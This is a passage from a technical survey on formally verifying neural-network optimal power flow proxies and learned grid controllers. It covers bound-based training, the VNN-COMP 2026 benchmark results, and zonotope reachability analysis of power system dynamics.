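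The researchers trained one network in each pair normally, penalising violations at the sampled points. For the other, they added a penalty on CROWN's upper bound on the violation anywhere in the operating region, averaged over the grid's components. Gradient descent can lower this bound just as it lowers prediction error. They used plain CROWN because readjusting the slopes at every training step would have been slow. In the voltage networks, they applied the penalty to voltages and currents first and to generator output later, because the McCormick bounds on power are only useful once the voltage and current ranges are narrow.

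They then checked the finished networks with the full α,β-CROWN tool on the exact AC formulas. The tool only decides whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, so they ran a binary search over thresholds. A proof that no violation exceeded the threshold lowered the upper end of the search range, while a counterexample or a timeout raised the lower end, so the upper end is a proven bound whenever the search stops. They allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

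The table shows how far the voltage networks could exceed the bus voltage limits, in pu. The sampled figures are the largest violations in 5,000 test scenarios, and the certified figures are bounds for the whole operating region.

| System | Ordinary training, sampled | Ordinary training, certified | Training with bounds, sampled | Training with bounds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
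| 118-bus | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A sampled maximum is a lower bound on the true worst case, because the network produced that violation. A certificate is an upper bound. On the 793-bus system, the true worst case therefore lies between 0.01 and 53.0 pu for the ordinary network, and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu for the one trained with bounds. These ranges overlap, so the drop in the upper bound from 53.0 to 0.35 pu does not show a 150-fold gain in safety. The largest sampled violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The 53.0 pu bound mostly reflects errors compounding through the layers, and training with bounds certainly improved how much a verifier can prove about the network.

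The gap between the columns also exists because the test scenarios assume a correlation of 0.75 between loads, whereas the certificate allows every load to vary independently.

A bound of 0.35 pu is far too large for an operator. With voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05 pu, it allows anything from 0.60 to 1.40 pu, and protection would normally disconnect equipment well before either extreme. The researchers say that the bound "might still need to be further reduced" before widespread use, which understates the problem. The network's true worst case may be close to the 0.05 pu found by sampling, but the certificate is too loose to justify using the dispatch unchecked. An operator could run a power flow calculation on each dispatch before using it, though this would be slower. The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional optimal power flow solver, while the power networks,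 which include that calculation, were 40 to 140 times as fast.

Some of the other results are complete certificates. On the 57-bus system, the certified line violation of the voltage network fell from 10.96 pu to zero, so no demand in the region makes its predicted flows exceed a line limit. The 118-bus power network is likewise certified never to set a generator voltage outside its limits. On the 793-bus system, the voltage network's bounds remained at 2.12 pu for lines and 4.66 pu for the active power of a generator, or 466 MW on the customary base of 100 MVA. The researchers argue that generator violations matter less because software can clip a setpoint to its limit. However, clipping a setpoint changes the flows and voltages elsewhere, and the certificate describes the dispatch before clipping.

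Training with bounds also reduced accuracy on the largest system. The average match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell from 89.5 to 84.9 percent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 percent for reactive power. Over the whole system, the mismatch was 1.3 percent for active power and 2.5 percent for reactive power, both above the 1 percent the researchers consider acceptable. Training time rose from about 20 to 28 hours.

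It is unclear how much of the remaining 0.35 pu comes from the network and how much from the verifier. When the researchers narrowed the range of loads, almost all certified violations for the power networks shrank to near zero. Those for the voltage networks stayed large even for very small ranges, which the researchers attributed to the nonlinear formulas and the time limits. Lines with very low impedance add to the problem because they turn small voltage errors into large current errors. At a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu. Running the verifier for longer might tighten some of these bounds without retraining.

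### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has included an AC optimal power flow benchmark since 2023. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the 23 problems in the first version. A simple search found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without branching and 21 when it branched only on ReLU neurons.

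The 2026 version had 69 problems based on nine networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem starts from a load profile with a known feasible solution and lets the loads vary around it. The tool must prove that violations of power balance and of line, generator and voltage limits stay below a tolerance, or find a counterexample.

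| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 98.6% |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 95.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 69.6% |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 58.0% |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 27.5% |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 24.6% |
| n2v | 13 | 3 | 23.2% |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0% |

α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for most problems and 308 seconds for the slowest it solved. Only one problem defeated every tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, solved a quarter of them. Vibecheck's two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and it came second overall.

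These scores are better evidence of how well the tools work than of whether the proxies are safe. The benchmark's load variation and tolerance were adjusted so that a simple search would not easily find a counterexample. A proof therefore covers only loads near one profile, with a tolerance chosen for the test, which is much weaker than a bound for all loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal.

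Rounding errors complicate the comparison of tools. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers run neural networks with limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers rerun the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

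Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding also affects the organisers' own run, so cases very close to the boundary remain ambiguous. A grid engineer can deal with this by requiring a margin. The feeder's margin of 0.006 pu is 60 times the competition's allowance. Low-impedance lines need more care because a voltage rounding error of 0.0000001 pu, typical of single-precision arithmetic, becomes a current error of 0.0005 pu on the line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu.

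Bugs in the verifier's software are a separate risk. α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the competition, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT received 94. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof with each "verified" answer. A small independent program could then check the proof, so an operator would not have to trust the verifier's code.

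## Reachable sets of power system dynamics

Bounds on a neural network's output cover a single decision, but a fault can set generators swinging against one another for several seconds, and a voltage or frequency may break its limit at any point during that time. To rule this out, a verifier computes the reachable set, which contains every state the grid can enter from a given set of starting states and disturbances. Researchers first developed methods for computing reachable sets of grids without learned controllers.

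Each simulation follows only one starting state. Althoff (2014), in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, considered a 30-bus test system whose starting states varied in 18 quantities. The set of starting states has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, corners. Simulating from every corner, at 1.5 seconds per simulation, would take four and a half days and still would not prove anything about the states between the corners, because the equations are nonlinear.

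### The differential-algebraic model

A generator's heavy rotor takes time to change speed, while voltages across the network adjust so quickly that most stability models treat the change as immediate. These models therefore combine differential and algebraic equations:

ẋ = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

The dot denotes a rate of change. The vector x contains the quantities that change gradually, such as rotor angles, rotor speeds and the internal states of controls. The vector y contains the voltage and phase angle at each bus, and g is the set of power flow equations. The inputs u include power setpoints and wind generation.

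In Althoff's model, a generator has a rotor angle δ, a speed ω and a turbine torque T:

δ̇ = ω − ωₛ

M ω̇ = T − P − D(ω − ωₛ)

Here ωₛ is the speed that matches the grid's nominal frequency, M is the inertia, D is the damping and P is the electrical power delivered. A third equation describes the governor, which adjusts the torque to hold the speed steady. With Althoff's parameters, P = 5EV sin(δ − θ), where E is the generator's internal voltage, and V and θ are the voltage and phase angle at its bus. A rotor that runs ahead of its bus delivers more power, which slows it down. The sine falls once δ − θ exceeds 90 degrees, so the braking weakens and the generator may lose synchronism with the rest of the grid. Engineers call a grid transiently stable if its generators stay in synchronism after a large disturbance.

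The method works only if the power flow equations determine y once x and u are known. Standard grid models have this property, called index 1, at ordinary operating points, but they can lose it near voltage collapse.

### Zonotopes

A verifier needs a way to describe sets in dozens of dimensions without listing their corners. Most methods for large grid models use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ, and consists of all points

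c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1.

Mathematicians call these vectors generators. "Edge vectors" avoids confusion with power plants.

A rotor's state can be plotted on a plane, with its angle deviation on the horizontal axis and its speed deviation on the vertical axis. A zonotope with centre (0, 0) and edge vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) is a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high. Adding a third edge vector, (1, 1), stretches it along the diagonal into a hexagon 6 units wide and 4 high, with an area of 20.

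Linear dynamics rotate and stretch a set. For a zonotope, the verifier computes this by multiplying the centre and each edge vector by a matrix. To add the effect of a disturbance, it appends the disturbance's edge vectors to the list. Both operations are exact. Plain intervals overestimate the size of a rotated set, and a swinging generator rotates the set in this plane. If a square rotates by 45 degrees and the verifier encloses it in a new upright square, the area doubles. After ten such steps the area is 1,024 times the original, although the true set has not grown.

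Zonotopes have a different problem, because their list of edge vectors gets longer at every step. The verifier eventually has to shorten it, typically by replacing many short vectors with a box that contains their combined effect. Replacing the whole hexagon with the smallest upright box would raise the area from 20 to 24. The extra 4 units are states the grid cannot reach, but the next step carries them forward with the rest. This over-approximation is sound because the computed set never omits a reachable state, but the set may grow until it crosses a voltage limit that the grid itself would not cross.

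### One step of the calculation

Althoff, Cvetković and Ilić (2012), in *Transient Stability Analysis by Reachable Set Computation*, applied the following procedure to the full differential-algebraic model, in steps of 8 milliseconds:

1. Enclose the current values of x in a zonotope.
2. Choose a point near the middle of the states expected during the step, solve the power flow equations there, and replace f and g by linear approximations around it.
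3. Guess a bound on the error of these approximations and treat the error as an extra disturbance.
4. Eliminate y and move the set forward in time. Enclose the sets at the start and end of the step in one zonotope, then enlarge it because trajectories between them may curve.
5. Calculate the range of y from the range of x, again allowing for the error.
6. Bound the linearisation error over all these states. If it is larger than the guess, enlarge the guess and return to step 4. If it is above a limit set by the user, split the set or shorten the time step.
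7. Shorten the list of edge vectors if necessary and start the next step.

In step 4, write f_x for the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to x, and similarly for the others. Leaving out inputs and errors, the linearised power flow equations give

Δy = −g_y⁻¹ g_x Δx,

where Δ denotes the deviation from the chosen point. Substituting this into the differential equation leaves Δẋ = A Δx, with A = f_x − f_y g_y⁻¹ g_x. After a step of length r, the deviation is e^(Ar) Δx, so one matrix moves the whole zonotope.

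The linearisation error is at most half the largest second derivative times the square of the distance from the chosen point. If E and V are both 1 pu, a generator delivers 5 sin φ, where φ is the angle between rotor and bus. Around φ = 0.5 radians, the error is at most 0.014 pu if the angle varies by ±0.1 radians, and 0.064 pu if it varies by ±0.2. Doubling the range more than quadruples this bound. A wide set therefore produces a large error, which widens the set further, and eventually no guess in step 3 may be large enough. The calculation then diverges without proving the grid either stable or unstable.

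The reachable set can grow without limit when the grid really is close to instability. Althoff simulated a power plant outage on the 14-bus system from the centre of the starting set, and the grid recovered from outages of up to 0.323 seconds, the critical clearing time. With an outage of that length, some other starting states led back to the original steady state and others to a different one, and the reachable set grew without limit once the plant reconnected. Althoff recommends shortening the outage until the whole set returns to the original steady state, which gives a clearing time that holds for every starting state in the set.

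### Results on systems of 9 to 30 buses

Althoff and colleagues modeled the 14-bus system with 14 differential and 28 algebraic variables and disconnected its largest power plant for 0.03 seconds. They continued the calculation until all values of x lay inside the starting set again, which happened at 4.32 seconds, after 540 steps and 65 minutes of computing. This proves that every trajectory returns to the starting set, but not that it stays there.

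Bounding the linearisation error takes about 90 percent of this method's computing time. That time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, whereas the rest grows with the third power. Althoff therefore divided the grid into regions and bounded the error in each one separately, but still propagated the state of the whole grid together. The resulting sets were only slightly larger. Propagating each region separately as well made the set explode after 0.27 seconds. It let voltages at the borders between regions follow any path within their bounds, including paths that would excite oscillations but could not occur in the connected grid.

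El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, in *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems*, divided the problem differently, treating each generator as a separate subsystem. They guessed a range for the voltage and phase angle at each generator's bus, computed the generators' reachable sets in parallel, and then used the equations of the undivided network to check whether the guessed ranges were wide enough. In a doctoral thesis, *Control and Stability of Power Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Elguindy, 2017), El-Guindy tested larger systems by disconnecting and reconnecting a transmission line instead of a power plant.

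| Study | System | Differential variables | Time, undivided | Time, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff | 14-bus | 15 | 1,536 s | 853 s |
| Althoff | 30-bus | 18 | 5,002 s | 1,428 s |
| El-Guindy and colleagues | 9-bus | 6 | 20 min | 51 s |
| Elguindy | 14-bus | 10 | not reported | 170 s |
| Elguindy | 30-bus | 12 | not reported | 382 s |

The 30-bus model in the thesis has 131 variables, but 119 of them are algebraic. It represents each generator by only its angle and speed, and holds turbine power and internal voltage constant. Althoff's model of the same system also includes governors, so the two computing times are not directly comparable.

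The thesis's guarantee also has a gap. Its check on the guessed ranges uses a linear approximation of the power flow equations but, unlike Althoff's method, does not add a bound on the approximation error, so a voltage could leave its guessed range undetected. All the randomly simulated trajectories stayed inside the computed sets, but a finite sample cannot rule out others that leave them. Elguindy also acknowledges that the method allows unrealistic combinations of voltages and angles and may therefore report a voltage violation that could not happen.

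All these results start from narrow sets of initial states. In Althoff's study, the initial rotor angles varied by 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees, either side of the steady state, and speeds by the equivalent of 0.016 hertz. These ranges cover small drifts around one operating point but not a day's range of loads and generation. His fastest run on the 30-bus system took 24 minutes for one fault. He reports that operators repeat their stability simulations for all probable contingencies every 10 to 30 minutes, so the method is better suited to offline studies of selected faults.

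### A faster answer to a narrower question

El-Guindy and colleagues used CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for computing reachable sets. Yue and Yogarathnam of Brookhaven National Laboratory built a grid analysis tool on CORA, described in *Formal Analysis for Dynamic Stability Assessment of Large Interconnected Grids under Uncertainties* (2020). They tested it on a model of three connected microgrids, which are small local networks with their own power sources. The model had 142 state variables, and the test covered one second after a 5 percent change in one source's power setting. They also applied the tool to a 68-bus model of the New England and New York grids with 16 generators. The models leave out the capacitance of power lines, and Yue and Yogarathnam warn that too large a time step makes the calculation diverge.

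CORA performed less well in a later comparison by Alalem Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026), *Beyond Binary Controllability*, which ran it for a 10-second horizon on linearised models of three grids. CORA took an average of 13.5 seconds on the 9-bus system and failed on the 39- and 200-bus systems. The final zonotopes for the 9-bus system, which has 12 differential variables, had between 6,865 and 34,057 edge vectors. Linearisation error cannot explain the failures, because the models were already linear. The failures show that an engineer cannot rely on CORA's automatic settings for a larger grid. They do not establish a maximum grid size, because the comparison used only those settings with one error tolerance, and Yue and Yogarathnam had obtained sets for a 68-bus system.

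Alalem Albustami and colleagues avoid constructing the set. They choose a target state, such as a full recovery of frequency and voltage after 10 seconds, and calculate its distance from the set of states that the controls could produce by then. This requires only the set's furthest extent in a given direction, which mathematicians call its support function. For the hexagon above, the extent to the right is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the sum of the edge vectors' horizontal lengths. A target at (4, 0) is therefore out of reach, by a distance of 1. In general, if h(v) is the extent in direction v and ξ the target, both measured from where the grid would end up without control, the margin is

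δ = min [h(v) − v·ξ], over all vectors v of length at most 1.

The margin δ (not the rotor angle here) is zero if the target is reachable. Otherwise it is the negative of the target's distance to the reachable set, so it is −1 in the example. In the comparison with CORA, the most accurate version of the method took 0.8 seconds on the 9-bus system, 0.7 seconds on the 39-bus system and 1.8 seconds on the 200-bus system.

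Much of this speed comes from computing the margin for only one target at one moment, so a voltage could violate its limit after three seconds and recover by the tenth without affecting the result. The grid model is linearised around one operating point with no bound on the linearisation error, an omission that matters after a large fault.

The margin also uses a different meaning of "reachable" from Althoff's sets, which contain every state that disturbances could drive the grid into. A safety proof requires all of those states to be acceptable. The margin instead assumes the best possible control inputs. A negative value proves, for the linear model, that no controller within the given limits can reach the target, so retraining a policy would not help. A value of zero means that suitable inputs exist, but a particular policy may not produce them.

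*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) also uses a linear model but follows the reachable set throughout the horizon. It covers grids that mix conventional generators with inverters. The computed sets are guaranteed only for the simplified model, so it checks the simplification against more detailed electromagnetic simulations.

### Faults, protection trips and controller limits

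A fault changes the system's equations. When a power plant disconnects, the power flow equations lose its contribution, and voltages jump to satisfy the new equations, while rotor angles and speeds continue from their previous values. Engineers call each set of equations a mode, and a system that moves between modes a hybrid system. The tests on the 9-, 14- and 30-bus systems used switching times fixed in advance, so all trajectories changed mode together and the verifier only had to solve the new equations for the whole set.

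Protection is harder because it reacts to the state of the grid. Suppose a relay disconnects a wind farm when the voltage falls below 0.90 pu, and the reachable voltages at some moment run from 0.88 to 0.93 pu. The wind farm trips in some trajectories and stays connected in others, so the verifier has to split the set and follow both parts. The part below 0.90 pu is generally not a zonotope, and enclosing it in one adds unreachable states. Trajectories also cross the threshold at different times. If ten relays may each trip or not, there are up to 1,024 combinations, before counting the order in which they trip. Many relays act only after the voltage has stayed low for a set time, so the model also needs a timer for each of them.

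Controller limits cause similar switches. A generator's voltage regulator stops responding once it reaches its maximum output, and an inverter limits its current during a fault. Each limit splits the equations into two cases, as a ReLU does, but a trajectory may reach and leave the limit several times.

*Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) lists earlier work that used such models to predict instability and to verify how a grid is controlled after a fault. Some early studies used level-set methods, which track the boundary of the reachable set on a mesh of points covering all possible states. These methods are accurate and handle nonlinear equations directly, but the mesh grows exponentially with the number of variables. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) put the practical limit at about four variables in *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control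 of Power System*. A verifier for a large grid therefore has to use looser sets, which are more likely to straddle a relay's threshold and force a split even when all the states the grid can actually reach are on one side.

### Models partly learned from data

Reachability analysis requires equations for the whole grid, but an operator may not have them for a neighbouring network or for equipment whose manufacturer keeps the controls secret. Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, replaced the missing equations with a neural network. It takes the state of the unknown part and the signals entering that part, and outputs the state's rate of change. Training adjusts the network until integrating its output reproduces the measured trajectories. The verifier then combines the trained network with the known equations and linearises the result as before.

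A set computed from this model could miss behaviour of the real grid because the neural network is only approximately right. Zhou and Zhang therefore add a range of possible errors to the predicted rates of change. They look for the narrowest range with which the computed set contains every measured trajectory at every recorded time. Suppose the computed set gives a frequency between 49.98 and 49.99 hertz after 0.01 seconds, but the measured value is 50.00. The allowed error in the rate of change must then be at least 1 hertz per second. To simplify the problem, they enclose the sets in boxes. A linear program then finds the range for each trajectory, and the final range covers all the individual ranges. Testing whether a model's reachable set contains the observed behaviour is called a conformance check.

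They tested the method on four simulated microgrids, treating one as unknown and letting each power source vary by 20 percent. They also had the true equations for that microgrid, so they could compute its reachable sets from both the learned model and the physical model. The learned model's sets closely enclosed the physical model's, both in normal operation and during a brief short circuit. This is a good result because the training data contained only ordinary fluctuations and no faults.

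The guarantee is still weaker than one based on known equations, because the error range covers only the recorded trajectories and an unrecorded fault could produce a larger error. A new measurement outside the computed set would prove the range too narrow, but measurements inside it support the range only for similar conditions. Yue and Yogarathnam, whose tool includes a comparable check, warn that the method performs poorly if important signals are missing from the data or if the grid's state changes a lot during the measurements. Faults cause such changes, and recordings of severe faults are rare.

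## Reachability with the learned controller in the loop

When a neural network is the controller in a closed loop, each action affects its next input, so a bound on its output, or even on the voltage after one action, does not cover what happens later.

The feeder example shows this within two steps. With k = 4, the deviation after the first action is at most 0.044 pu, within the 0.05 limit. The table continues the calculation for d = 0.06 and adds a controller with k = 5.

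| Step | k = 4: q | k = 4: e | k = 5: q | k = 5: e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0600 | 0 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | −0.1600 | 0.0440 | −0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | −0.0960 | 0.0504 | −0.1000 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | −0.1216 | 0.0478 | −0.1500 | 0.0450 |
| 4 | −0.1114 | 0.0489 | −0.1250 | 0.0475 |

With k = 4, the inverter first absorbs 0.16 pu of reactive power. The controller then measures a smaller deviation and cuts the absorption to 0.096 pu, and the voltage rises past its limit. The inverter's output stays between −0.16 and 0 pu throughout, so a bound on the output could not reveal the violation.

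For gains up to 10, the deviation at the second step is 0.06 − 0.04κ(1 − κ), where κ = k/10. This is smallest at k = 5, where it is exactly 0.05 pu. Gains above 10 give 0.06 pu or more. Only the controller with k = 5 therefore meets the limit, and it has no margin.

### Keeping the state and the action linked

To prove the limit for k = 5, a verifier has to track how the voltage depends on d. For d between 0 and 0.06, e(1) lies between 0 and 0.04, so ReLU(e(1) − 0.02) lies between 0 and 0.02. A verifier that stores only these ranges combines the largest d with the smallest action and gets e(2) ≤ 0.06 pu. That combination cannot occur, because the inverter is idle only if e(1) is at most 0.02, and d = 0.06 gives e(1) = 0.04.

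CROWN's sloping lines preserve the connection. With the lower line at slope 1,

e(2) = d − 0.5 ReLU(e(1) − 0.02) ≤ d − 0.5(e(1) − 0.02).

The verifier now needs a lower bound on e(1) in terms of d. At the first step, the input to the ReLU runs from −0.02 to 0.04, and the upper line over this range is 2d/3. Hence e(1) ≥ d − 0.5 × 2d/3 = 2d/3, and

e(2) ≤ d − 0.5(2d/3 − 0.02) = 2d/3 + 0.01 ≤ 0.05 pu.

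This calculation treats two control steps as one deeper neural network. Every further step adds another copy of the policy and the grid model, and the small errors of the sloping lines add up. Most methods therefore compute one reachable set per step and use it as the starting set for the next:

1. Enclose the possible states in a set of a simple shape.
2. Bound the policy's action over that set, preferably by linear functions of the state.
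3. Substitute these bounds into the grid equations, so that the action's dependence on the state carries over, and compute the next set for all permitted disturbances.
4. If the bounds are too loose, split the starting set and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each piece.
5. Compare the result with the limits, then continue from it.

In step 3, an engineer could bound the policy's output with one tool and pass that range to a reachability tool as an unknown disturbance. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that directly combining the two kinds of tool can give overly loose sets. Their algorithm splits the set again at every time step. Splitting tightens the policy's bounds, but halving each state's range once in a 16-state model produces 65,536 pieces.

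### Methods and their costs

Jafarpour and colleagues use boxes, which have a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. They build a system with twice as many variables, one for each bound, in which each bound moves outward at least as fast as any state on that side of the box. A single simulation of this system gives a box at each moment that contains all the trajectories.

The tightness of the box depends on how the method bounds the policy. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x + u and the policy sets u = −2x. Over the box from −1 to 1, u ranges from −2 to 2. The "global" version of the method combines the upper edge, x = 1, with the largest u, so the edge appears to move outward at a rate of 3. The "hybrid" version uses only the actions possible at that edge, where u = −2, so the edge moves inward at a rate of 1. A "local" version reruns CROWN for each state at every step,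 which takes more computation. On a vehicle model with four states, the hybrid boxes were close in size to the local ones and much faster to compute.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) replaces each neuron y = ReLU(x) with the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. It adds conditions that link pairs of neurons and relaxes the problem to a semidefinite program, the same type of convex problem that Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis used for AC power flow. The program bounds how far the next reachable set extends in a chosen direction, so enclosing the set in a polytope takes one program for each face. Two extra layers of ReLU neurons represent the limits on the control action. The method requires linear dynamics, and each neuron enlarges the matrix in the program. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis,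 2023) cites an earlier comparison in which semidefinite programs gave tighter sets than linear programs but took longer.

Zonotopes can keep the link between variables by using the same factor in several of them. On the feeder with k = 5, let d = 0.04 + 0.02β, with β between −1 and 1, which covers every positive d for which the inverter acts. Then e(1) = 0.03 + 0.01β and e(2) = 0.035 + 0.015β, so e(2) is at most 0.05 pu. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors. If a voltage is 1 + 0.05β, they can represent its square exactly as 1 + 0.1β + 0.0025β², whereas an ordinary zonotope has to enclose the β² term in an interval. Sums and products stay exact, but the list of terms grows, as it does for ordinary zonotopes.

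Other functions, such as the smooth sigmoid used in some neural networks, need a polynomial approximation with a guaranteed error, usually a Taylor expansion around the middle of the set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that for many such functions a Taylor expansion cannot certify sets beyond a certain width, however many terms it has. They instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole set. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. Taylor expansions do worst on sharp sigmoid gates that blend two control modes, at the point where the controller switches between them. With the Chebyshev bounds, some closed-loop results changed from "unknown"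 to "proven".

Hybrid zonotopes add factors that can only be −1 or 1, so they can represent both states of a ReLU exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them to compute exact reachable sets when ReLU networks model both the controller and the system it controls. The amount of computation rises with the number of undecided neurons, as in mixed-integer verification. Users can therefore cap the number of binary factors, in which case the method approximates some undecided neurons with triangles, selecting the neurons by triangle area. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe set to the starting states that lead there, which gives engineers concrete counterexamples.

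More frequent control usually improves performance, but it also makes verification harder, because the same period takes more steps and each step adds approximation error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point to earlier results in which raising the control frequency shrank the region that a verifier could prove safe. Their method treats control as continuous. It divides the state space into cells, fits a linear model to the policy around each one, and adds enough noise to cover the difference between the model and the policy. A standard reachability tool then finds which cells the system can move to from each cell. They applied the method to an aircraft taxiing system whose motion has only two state variables. As with level-set methods, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

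| Method | Set passed to the next step | Tightness | Main driver of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval embedding | Box | Loose unless split | Number of pieces and CROWN runs |
| Semidefinite program | Polytope or ellipsoid | Tighter than linear programs in one comparison | Neurons and states in one matrix |
| Polynomial zonotope | Curved set with shared factors | Keeps nonlinear dependence | Number and degree of terms |
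| Hybrid zonotope | Set with binary factors | Exact for ReLU networks if uncapped | Undecided neurons |
| Continuous-time cell graph | List of cells | Limited by cell size and added noise | Number of cells |

### Results on grid models

Gates and colleagues applied their method to frequency control across four generation areas. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, June 2026) certified voltage and frequency on two standard test systems. Two of the three researchers also worked on the reachability margin described in the previous section. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for wind turbines in a microgrid.

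| Case | Learned policy? | Model | Horizon | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues, four areas | Yes | Linear, 16 states | 3 steps of 1 s | Reachable sets, not compared with a limit |
| Albustami and colleagues, Kundur system | No | Nonlinear, 4 generators | 1.5 s | Generator voltages within limits |
| Albustami and colleagues, 39-bus | No | Nonlinear, 10 generators | 2.5 s | Generator frequencies within limits |
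| Kamal and colleagues, microgrid | Yes | Linear, 4 states | Unlimited | Stability condition imposed in training |

In the four-area case, each area has a rotor angle, a frequency, a mechanical power and a steam valve position. Each controller takes inputs from its own area and its neighbours, and processes them with ReLU networks that have two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Gates and colleagues trained these networks to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan the next actions. They then changed the load in every area by 0.15 and computed the reachable sets over three seconds.

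The initial sets let frequency vary by only 0.0000001 either side of its starting value, in the model's units, and mechanical power by 0.001. The method also treats the load change as known exactly. The case shows the calculation works for several learned controllers acting on connected areas, but it does not prove that frequency stays within a safe band for any useful range of conditions.

The more significant result is a reduction in computing time. Gates and colleagues solved a separate semidefinite program for each area, using only the states of that area and its neighbours. On a line of five vehicles with neural network controllers, the divided method took 21 seconds and the undivided one more than 11 hours, and both gave the same bounds. By contrast, Althoff's sets grew explosively when he propagated regions of a grid separately. A likely reason is that Gates and colleagues pass boxes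 from step to step. A box already omits how the vehicles' states depend on one another, so dividing the problem loses no further information.

Albustami and colleagues used a much more detailed grid model that includes the power flow equations. Their controllers are conventional regulators and governors with an added safety filter based on a control barrier function, a function that is positive inside the limits and negative outside. For a voltage v, it is

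h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v).

The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find which of the commands that satisfy the limit is closest to the original command. If no available command satisfies the limit, the filter permits a violation and the guarantee no longer applies. The theory would also allow a learned policy underneath the filter, but Albustami and colleagues did not test one.

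Both certificates cover a 2 percent rise in load. On the Kundur system, a two-area test grid, the four generator voltages stay at least 0.0131 pu inside the band from 0.95 to 1.05 pu. On the 39-bus system, generator frequencies stay at least 0.400 hertz inside a band of plus or minus 0.5 hertz. The 39-bus calculation took 125 steps and about eight minutes, and it does not cover voltages.

The usefulness of such a certificate depends on the bounds assumed for the load. The theory limits the load's rate of change and its higher derivatives, but these limits alone would let the load reach about 4,000 times its nominal value within 1.5 seconds. Albustami and colleagues therefore considered only loads within 1 percent of a forecast path. In harder tests, they raised the load on the 39-bus system by 15 and 20 percent. At 20 percent, the filter prevented a voltage collapse but could not keep voltages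 within the band, so no certificate was possible. On a 140-bus system, preparing the equations for the filter did not finish in a practical time.

Their reachability calculation also simplifies the filter, either by assuming that it never intervenes or by letting its command take any value within the permitted range. Letting the command vary freely is sound, and a certificate obtained that way would hold for a learned policy confined to the same range. However, it ignores how the action depends on the state, so it cannot account for the benefit of a policy acting at the right moment.

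Kamal and colleagues use a different type of guarantee. Their policy briefly draws on the kinetic energy of a wind turbine's rotor when a disturbance lowers the frequency. Training includes a condition under which a quadratic Lyapunov function of the four states decreases at every step. If the trained network meets this condition, the linear model settles back to its steady state over an unlimited horizon. The condition omits the disturbance and does not bound how far the frequency drops before settling, so they tested the frequency limits by simulation on a modified 33-node microgrid. With several turbines, they report that deviations stay "close to" the limits, which is weaker than staying within them.

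These cases fit a pattern that Albustami and colleagues find in earlier work on barrier and Lyapunov methods for frequency and voltage control, much of which uses reinforcement learning. The certificates are either learned from data, and may contain errors, or proved for reduced models that omit the power flow equations. A proof for such a model cannot directly show that bus voltages stay within limits, because the model leaves those voltages out.

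### After the last step

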